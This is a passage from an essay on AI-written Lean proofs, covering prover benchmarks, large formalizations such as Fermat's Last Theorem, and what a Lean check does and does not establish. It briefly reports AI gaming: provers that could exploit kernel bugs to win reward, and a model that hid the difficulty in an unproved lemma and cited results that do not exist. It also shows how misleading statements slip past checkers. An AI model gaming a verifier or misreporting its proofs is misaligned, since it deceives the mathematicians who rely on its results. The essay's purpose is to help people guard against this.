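| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | up to 8,192 tries (miniF2F) or 1,024 (PutnamBench) | 88.9% | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof | 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof | 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof, test-time training | 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 45.5% |
| AlphaProof, test-time training | 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 56.1% |

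The miniF2F columns are not quite comparable, because AlphaProof had the corrected statements. On PutnamBench the gap is too large for such details to matter. AlphaProof needed enormous computing power to reach its top score, but after two minutes on one chip its score was already five times V2's. Generating a thousand long proofs with a model of V2's size can hardly have used less computing power than that, so most of the difference at the two-minute level must come from AlphaProof's far larger training run.

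Both benchmarks have a flaw that is harder to repair. Many contest problems ask for an answer, such as the largest n with some property. The usual Lean version states the answer, for instance 12, and the prover only has to prove it correct. Liu and colleagues call this "Easy Mode". In their "Hard Mode", the statement leaves both the answer and the proof for the prover to fill in. They found that 194 of the 244 miniF2F test problems could take this form.

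Some systems benefit more than others from being given the answer. Liu and colleagues report that general-purpose language models found over 80% of the answers on PutnamBench problems where formal provers succeeded on under 10%. Guessing an answer is easier than proving it, so these figures do not show that models are eight times better at mathematics in prose than in a formal language. They do suggest that a prover paired with a general-purpose model loses little when the answer is missing, as with AlphaProof in 2024, when Gemini's guesses always included the right answer. A prover working alone would lose much more. Hard Mode also needs a human marker or a strict rule about the form of answers, because otherwise a system could answer "the set of all numbers that satisfy the inequality", which is correct and trivial to prove.

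### The harder tests of 2026

PutnamBench took about a year longer to saturate than miniF2F. Aleph Prover, from the company Logical Intelligence, has solved all 672 problems in the benchmark's current version. Moalla and colleagues solved 670 with OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5, and the last two after extra attempts, for about $18 per problem compared with Aleph's $74. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a cheap general-purpose model, solved 598 problems in h1 at about $1 each.

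Moalla and colleagues' best results on newer tests, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a single run per problem, show where difficulty remains:

| Benchmark | Contents | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2026 | the year's Olympiad problems | 6 of 6 |
| FATE-X | algebra at the level of doctoral exams or beyond | 90 of 100 |
| FC100-solved | research conjectures with known solutions | 78 of 100 |
| FormalQualBench | theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams | 14 of 23 |

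The Lean FRO hosts a harder and more open-ended test, lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*. Its organizers accept theorems that can be stated with Mathlib's existing definitions plus about a page of setup, and they prefer those with a published proof in prose. Anyone may submit a solution. A program called comparator decides whether it counts, and readable or reusable code earns no extra credit. The organizers usually dropped a problem as too easy if Aristotle could solve it with a single query, which puts Aristotle at a disadvantage against other competitors.

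Around June 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover led an early version of the lean-eval ranking with 45 problems solved. Axiom Prover, from the startup Axiom Math, now leads with 264, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture and John Milnor's theorem that exotic seven-dimensional spheres exist. The problem set keeps growing and entrants choose how much to spend, so the ranking is better evidence of what AI can now formalize than of which system is most efficient.

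A published proof can help a model that memorized it in training, or one that can translate it into Lean but could not find a proof itself. Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *FormalProofBench*, guard against memorization by keeping their graduate-level problems private. Cao, Qiu and colleagues, in *Live Lean Triathlon*, plan to add 20 new theorems every six months. They also give each theorem in three forms: the bare statement, the statement with intermediate lemmas in Lean, and the statement with a full proof in prose. A model that succeeds only with the prose proof has shown that it can translate proofs well, but not that it can find them.

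### General-purpose models with Lean as a tool

Most of the leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose models that work on a Lean file as a programmer would. They edit a few lines, compile, read the errors and edit again. The leading systems no longer fit the step-by-step or whole-proof categories. In h1, the model can also search Mathlib and test fragments. When Lean rejects a finished proof, the model summarizes what it has learned and continues from the same file.

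AxProverBase has its model rewrite the complete proof after each round of feedback. With the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the same limit of $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems and h1 solved 69. Part of the gap was avoidable, since 42% of AxProverBase's failed compilations stopped at an invalid import. But rewriting the whole proof also wastes some of the budget, because the model regenerates lines that were already correct.

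Google DeepMind built AlphaProof Nexus on a similar loop and tried it on open problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and also let it send subgoals to AlphaProof and build on a shared pool of unfinished proofs, which cheaper models ranked by promise.

Erdős problem 125, which had been open since 1996, shows how Gemini and AlphaProof work together. It involves two sets: the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question was whether the sums of one number from each set make up a positive share of the integers, as measured by lower density. Gemini guessed that they do not and sketched a proof. AlphaProof filled every gap but one, so Gemini split that one into three smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof proved them all.

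The system solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried, for a few hundred dollars each, and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. When it failed, Gemini had often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem, and left that lemma unproved. In other cases it relied on "established results" that did not exist. A reader might have missed either fault in a prose proof, but in Lean both leave a visible `sorry`.

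Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem tested language models on a very long proof that was already known. The theorem states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete Lean version in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, or about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate.

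Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The team then switched to Prove2Me, a platform built by DAPLab (2026) at Columbia University and its collaborators. It keeps a graph of all the theorem statements and their dependencies, so each agent can see what to prove next. It stores statements and proofs in separate files so that Lean has less to recompile. It also describes each statement in ordinary language so that other agents can find and reuse it.

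According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes set priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents usually checked whether a statement was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false ones early. They had a lot of human work to draw on: a published account of Wiles's argument, Mathlib, and 106 files that they adapted from two earlier formalization projects. The model was general-purpose, and the run used about six billion output tokens.

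The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalization. That seems right, since nobody doubted the theorem and a project that experts expected to take years took less than two weeks. Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that the feat "hardly caused a stir", and that people no longer need to write Lean themselves.

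New results are now often published with Lean versions. OpenAI released a Lean formalization with its paper proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down in finite time. The proof took about 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem, that Anthropic and then OpenAI released that month, both with Lean versions. In December an OpenAI model constructed exotic four-dimensional spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean.

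### Does a model need formal training?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal results in 2025 with proofs written in prose, which raised the question of whether anyone still needed to train models specially to write formal proofs.

Hubert and colleagues argue that models should be trained to write formal proofs because nobody can reliably check prose proofs at scale, especially for open problems, which have no known answer to compare with. On this view, success at the Olympiad is a poor guide to performance on open problems, because the Olympiad has expert judges and uses problems that someone has already solved.

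Others argue that prose offers far more to learn from than Lean, and that a strong general model can pick up Lean as it would any programming language. Moalla and colleagues connect this to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that general methods backed by more computing eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Their evidence is strong. In h1, DeepSeek V4 Flash matched AlphaProof's 50 solutions on FC100-solved with a limit of roughly $0.30 per problem. On FATE-X it solved 43 problems, while Leanstral 1.5, a model trained for Lean, solved 34. On the 2025 Putnam competition, GPT-5.2 solved all twelve problems in Lean. Seed-Prover 1.5, which ByteDance trained for the task, solved eleven, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

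GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, and Axiom's specialized prover both proved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad in Lean, so the results don't favour either approach. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $8 per problem, and Axiom has not reported its prover's cost. Two years earlier, AlphaProof needed two to three days of training per problem.

Results on open problems are more mixed. When Tsoukalas and colleagues removed AlphaProof and the shared pool from Nexus, the simple loop still solved all nine Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest. They had chosen those nine because the full system could solve them, so the test excluded any problems that only the simple loop could solve. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with Nexus on six of the problems, using the same Gemini model. On five, h1 succeeded more often than the full system, at less than half the cost. On the sixth, Erdős 125, all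 sixteen of h1's attempts failed. Evidently a specialized prover still helps with some problems, even if most can now be solved without one.

This evidence counts against building a separate model only for Lean, which is a narrower conclusion than the slogan about general methods suggests. It does not show that formal training is useless, because the companies do not disclose how much Lean training their general-purpose models get. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been trained on millions of Lean problems.

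In research, people and models combine prose arguments with Lean proofs. The first Erdős problem that AI solved on its own, with no earlier solution in the literature, was number 728, in January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro found an argument in prose and Aristotle turned it into Lean, as *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts. Anthropic reports that writing Lean seems to help Claude find new results, because Claude uses partial formal proofs to test its ideas. It is harder to tell whether training on Lean also makes a model better at mathematics in prose. A proper test would need two versions of the same model, one trained with Lean and one without, and only AI companies could afford to make them at the frontier.

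## What a Lean check shows about an AI-written proof

AI companies now often announce a theorem with the assurance that Lean has checked the proof. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard rejects two simple reactions to this: that Lean code makes a paper certainly correct, and that the check means little because Lean has had bugs and AI systems cheat. He proposes four questions to ask of the code:

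1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

A proof can pass all four tests without anyone understanding it, and mathematicians disagree about how much that matters.

### The statement

Apart from the choice of letters, Buzzard's first example is this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

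```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles it anyway, since `def` only gives the statement a name. Requiring x, y and z to be positive fixes it.

A mistake in a Lean statement is worse when it makes the statement easier to prove than when it makes it false, since nobody can prove a false statement. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built an easier version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. His Lean version replaces the equation with a subtraction, in effect requiring two primes whose sum minus the even number is 0. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and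 3 satisfy the statement for every even number from 6 up. The proof correctly passed six kernel checks because it is a valid proof of the Lean statement, even though that statement is not Goldbach's conjecture.

The safeguard is for someone to read the statement and every definition it depends on. That is easy for two lines of code but hard for much of modern mathematics, because Mathlib still lacks many of the definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code that are not in Mathlib.

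Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups has the same difficulty. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general family. The file with the Lean statement imports over 250,000 lines from the AI-written library Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, and in November 2026 Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic groups among them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. The proof is therefore good evidence against mistakes that make the theorem false, but not against a definition loose enough to admit extra groups, which would make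 the theorem easier to prove. However, a few experts could check the definitions by reading those 5,600 lines, without reading the proof.

Sometimes the Lean code leaves out a paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Lean code accompanies 290 of the theorems, but in about 38 of those cases the paper's main theorem is missing from the code, and OpenAI never claimed that the code included it. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. One of the papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself. A reader, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis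 also lacks the main theorem.

Buzzard adds that for many of the papers nobody has yet worked through all four questions, though he has no reason to expect failures.

### The theorem and the written argument

Even if the Lean statement is right, the Lean proof may not be the proof in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue this about OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the easier one, an AI system receives a correct Lean statement and a written proof, and it succeeds if it produces any proof of the statement that Lean accepts. Only the harder task tests the written proof, because the system has to translate every definition, lemma and step faithfully.

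Lean can accept a formal proof even when the informal proof it was meant to translate is wrong. For example, the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof of this, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked to write that argument in Lean. The model instead returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

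OpenAI documents two mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in detail. The first is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns a smooth function F on a two-dimensional torus and the function φ whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is F. The paper bounds φ and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The second is in equation (10.19), an estimate of the effect of pressure that the paper uses to prove that a solution is unique. The paper's bound depends only on the local size of the difference between two velocity fields. The Lean bound also depends on the gradient of that difference and has a different proof.

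Neither mismatch shows an error. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. The extra derivative looks harmless. The paper's proof sums a Fourier series whose terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, where k ranges over a two-dimensional grid. That series converges, so the stronger bound follows from the paper's own argument if its earlier estimates hold. The Lean proof uses the fourth power, which requires one more derivative, but F has derivatives of every order. The two pressure bounds are harder to compare, so a specialist would have to check the paper's version separately.

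OpenAI's repository offers formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper. That description fits the main theorem but not these two estimates. No substantive public reply to Bastounis and colleagues seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Their theoretical argument is less useful in practice. They show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop, and no algorithm can solve it for every program. But their result covers all possible texts, so it is a poor guide to how hard it is to compare one paper with its code. In their own demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra took just over three minutes to describe each mismatch once they had directed it to the right lemma or equation.

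Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the Navier–Stokes result. That confidence is justified for the theorem, but the paper still needs the same review as any other, as Bastounis and colleagues recommend.

### Compilation and axioms

Anyone who wants to rely on Lean code should compile it, but large AI-written projects are difficult to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. He soon ran out of memory, and told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it. Few mathematicians could repeat this without similar help.

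Small projects have a different problem. Code that compiles under one release of Lean may fail under the next. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an AI-written website's review of its own 26 Lean files, based on Buzzard's questions. Two files no longer compiled under the current release, and only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions specified a Lean version. The review also found 13 statements on the site that went beyond what the files prove.

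Code can compile without proving the theorem if it contains a `sorry` or if the author has added the conclusion as an axiom, but `#print axioms` exposes both. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms:

| Axiom | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `propext` | treating two statements as equal if each implies the other |
| `Quot.sound` | treating equivalent objects as equal, as in arithmetic on a clock |
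| `Classical.choice` | choosing an element from any collection that is not empty |

Comparator, the program that judges entries to the lean-eval ranking, automates this test. A person writes the theorem in a "challenge" file, and the AI system's proof goes in a "solution" file. Comparator checks that the solution proves the named theorem as the challenge states it and uses only permitted axioms. The documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists the three standard axioms as an example of what to permit. A reader can therefore study a short challenge file instead of searching the AI's code for altered definitions, but the challenge has to be right. OpenAI's Lean file for the Lech paper is a comparator challenge, and the theorem in it is the corollary.

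A tick in the code editor is weaker evidence. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue ticks beside a nonsensical short proof of the theorem. The bug was in a function that extracts pieces of text, not in the kernel's rules, and the Lean developers have since fixed it.

*What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous Sonny, compares the safeguards on seven tiny files, six of them misleading. All seven compiled. `#print axioms` and strict rules about axioms caught two of the misleading files. Another bypassed the kernel, and only a separate replay of the proof exposed it. The other three used misleading definitions or types and passed every automated check, so only a reader could catch them.

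### Two bugs in two checkers

A replay is only as reliable as the kernel that performs it. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main external checker, accepted it.

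The proof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition, so an author could hide an invalid expression there. This made it possible to prove `False`, from which every other statement follows. Nanoda checked that part, but the version Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which the proof also exploited. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a short example and reported it, and the Lean FRO pushed a fix an hour later.

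The release note *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) warns that the bug could get past comparator too, and advises users who may face malicious proofs to update both nanoda and Lean. An ordinary mathematician could hardly have triggered the bug by accident, because Lean's normal input checks catch the invalid expression. Only a program that passed a definition directly to the kernel could trigger it.

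An AI prover might exploit a bug in Lean, since a system rewarded whenever Lean accepts its output gets the same reward for doing so as for finding a proof. But Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to. Kumar thinks it is a coincidence that his proof appeared so soon after the report of the nanoda bug, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report.

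The episode revived an old argument about how to build proof assistants. Lean produces a complete proof term so that other programs can recheck it. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, favours an older design that stores no proofs and relies on the programming language to ensure that only the rules of logic can create a theorem. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness bug that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He regards proof terms as a cumbersome backup that fails when the main system does.

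Two days later de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for more bugs, and that nanoda caught all the bugs the system found. This shows that a second checker can block errors that the first would let through, and Kumar's proof needed a bug in each. But these bugs came from a deliberate search, so Paulson may still be right that no external checker had ever exposed a false proof in ordinary use.

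Independence matters as much as the number of checkers. Lean4lean, another external checker, had the same bug as Lean because its author had copied that part of the official kernel's design. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, had already warned that features added to Lean 4 for speed had introduced soundness bugs, whereas nobody had reported any in an earlier version. One of the features he listed was support for nested inductive types, where the Collatz bug turned up two years later. He recommended testing, independent checkers and formal verification of the checker itself.

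### Verified kernels

Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included the `lake check` command, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down copy of the official kernel. With the `--paranoid` option, it also uses four other kernels and a version of the official one that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes two of the four other kernels, which are especially relevant to AI-written proofs because AI wrote these kernels too.

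Con-leche is the first Lean kernel that is itself written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner at the Lean FRO. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In other words, mathematicians can interpret all the definitions and theorems as facts about sets. Since `False` has no such interpretation, con-leche cannot accept a proof of it, provided that three assumptions hold:

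- The set theory is consistent. Carneiro's original model of Lean used ZFC, the usual foundation of mathematics, plus some very large infinities called inaccessible cardinals. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.
- The official Lean kernel, which checked the proof, made no mistake in doing so.
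- The compiler and runtime turn con-leche's code into a program that behaves as the code specifies.

Few mathematicians would worry about the first assumption. The second is circular but still has some value, since a false consistency proof would have to exploit a bug in the official kernel. Con-ron addresses the third. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to share exactly the same fault, so agreement between the two kernels is strong evidence. When a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians checked it with con-leche.

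The new kernel is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Even so, AI-written libraries are growing beyond what external checkers can handle. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, but a proof of one theorem in information theory, the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, has over 50 million. Some people in the Lean community are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines. If con-leche's running time grew in proportion to length, it would take about 11 hours to check a billion lines. At present, a checker also has to recheck everything after a change. De Moura says the current approach does not scale to such sizes. The FRO is working on a compact binary format for exported proofs and on incremental checking, so that a checker only has to examine what has changed.

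### Proofs that nobody understands

A Lean check doesn't give people an understanding of the proof. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that doing so is "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks mathematicians come to know a theorem by trying to doubt it. For example, someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will fail and see why it can cross at no more than two. Lean automates the doubting, but a person who only reads the certificate never makes that attempt. Friedman is therefore troubled that people treated OpenAI's problems as solved on the day the papers came out. The models had spent an average of three hours on each result, and mathematicians hadn't had time to study any of them.

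Friedman's complaint is about what mathematicians know, so better software does not remove it. One could reply that mathematicians already rely on many theorems whose proofs they have never read, and that Lean is a better authority than a journal because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. But that only answers a worry about whether the theorem is true.

Hales instead values mathematics that is consistent, and reliable enough to support science and civilization. An engineer who uses a theorem needs it to be true, whether or not anyone finds the proof illuminating. OpenAI's papers offer some support for this view. Three of those without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. A kernel catches this kind of mistake even when a tired reader would miss it.

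Formalizing a proof to make sure it is correct also takes much less human work than it used to. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. In 2026 the company Math Inc. used AI to formalize the solution to the same problem in 24 dimensions, also in about 500,000 lines, about a week after announcing the proof for eight dimensions. Later pruning reduced the code to about 200,000 lines, which is still far too long for anyone to read for insight.

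Hales's argument is stronger for deciding whether to use a theorem, while Friedman's is stronger for deciding whether mathematicians have finished with a problem. But people who want to understand a result will mostly read the written paper, and the Navier–Stokes case shows that the paper's argument may not be the one Lean checked.

### Harmonic's promise of no hallucinations

Harmonic promotes Aristotle as a system that does not hallucinate, because Lean verifies its answers. This claim is reasonable if a person supplies the right Lean statement and Aristotle returns a proof that uses only the standard axioms and passes several up-to-date kernels. But if the user asks a question in English, Aristotle has to translate it into Lean, and a mistranslation can result in a valid proof of a different statement.

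That risk did not arise at the 2025 Olympiad because people wrote the formal statements. However, two of the proofs used `native_decide`, so they relied on more than the kernel. There is no sign that Aristotle has exploited a kernel bug, and anyone who has kept its older proofs can recheck them with the new kernels.

The Lean check does not cover Aristotle's prose. Its informal draft for problem 4 of that Olympiad contained a faulty argument, even though Aristotle proved the theorem in Lean.
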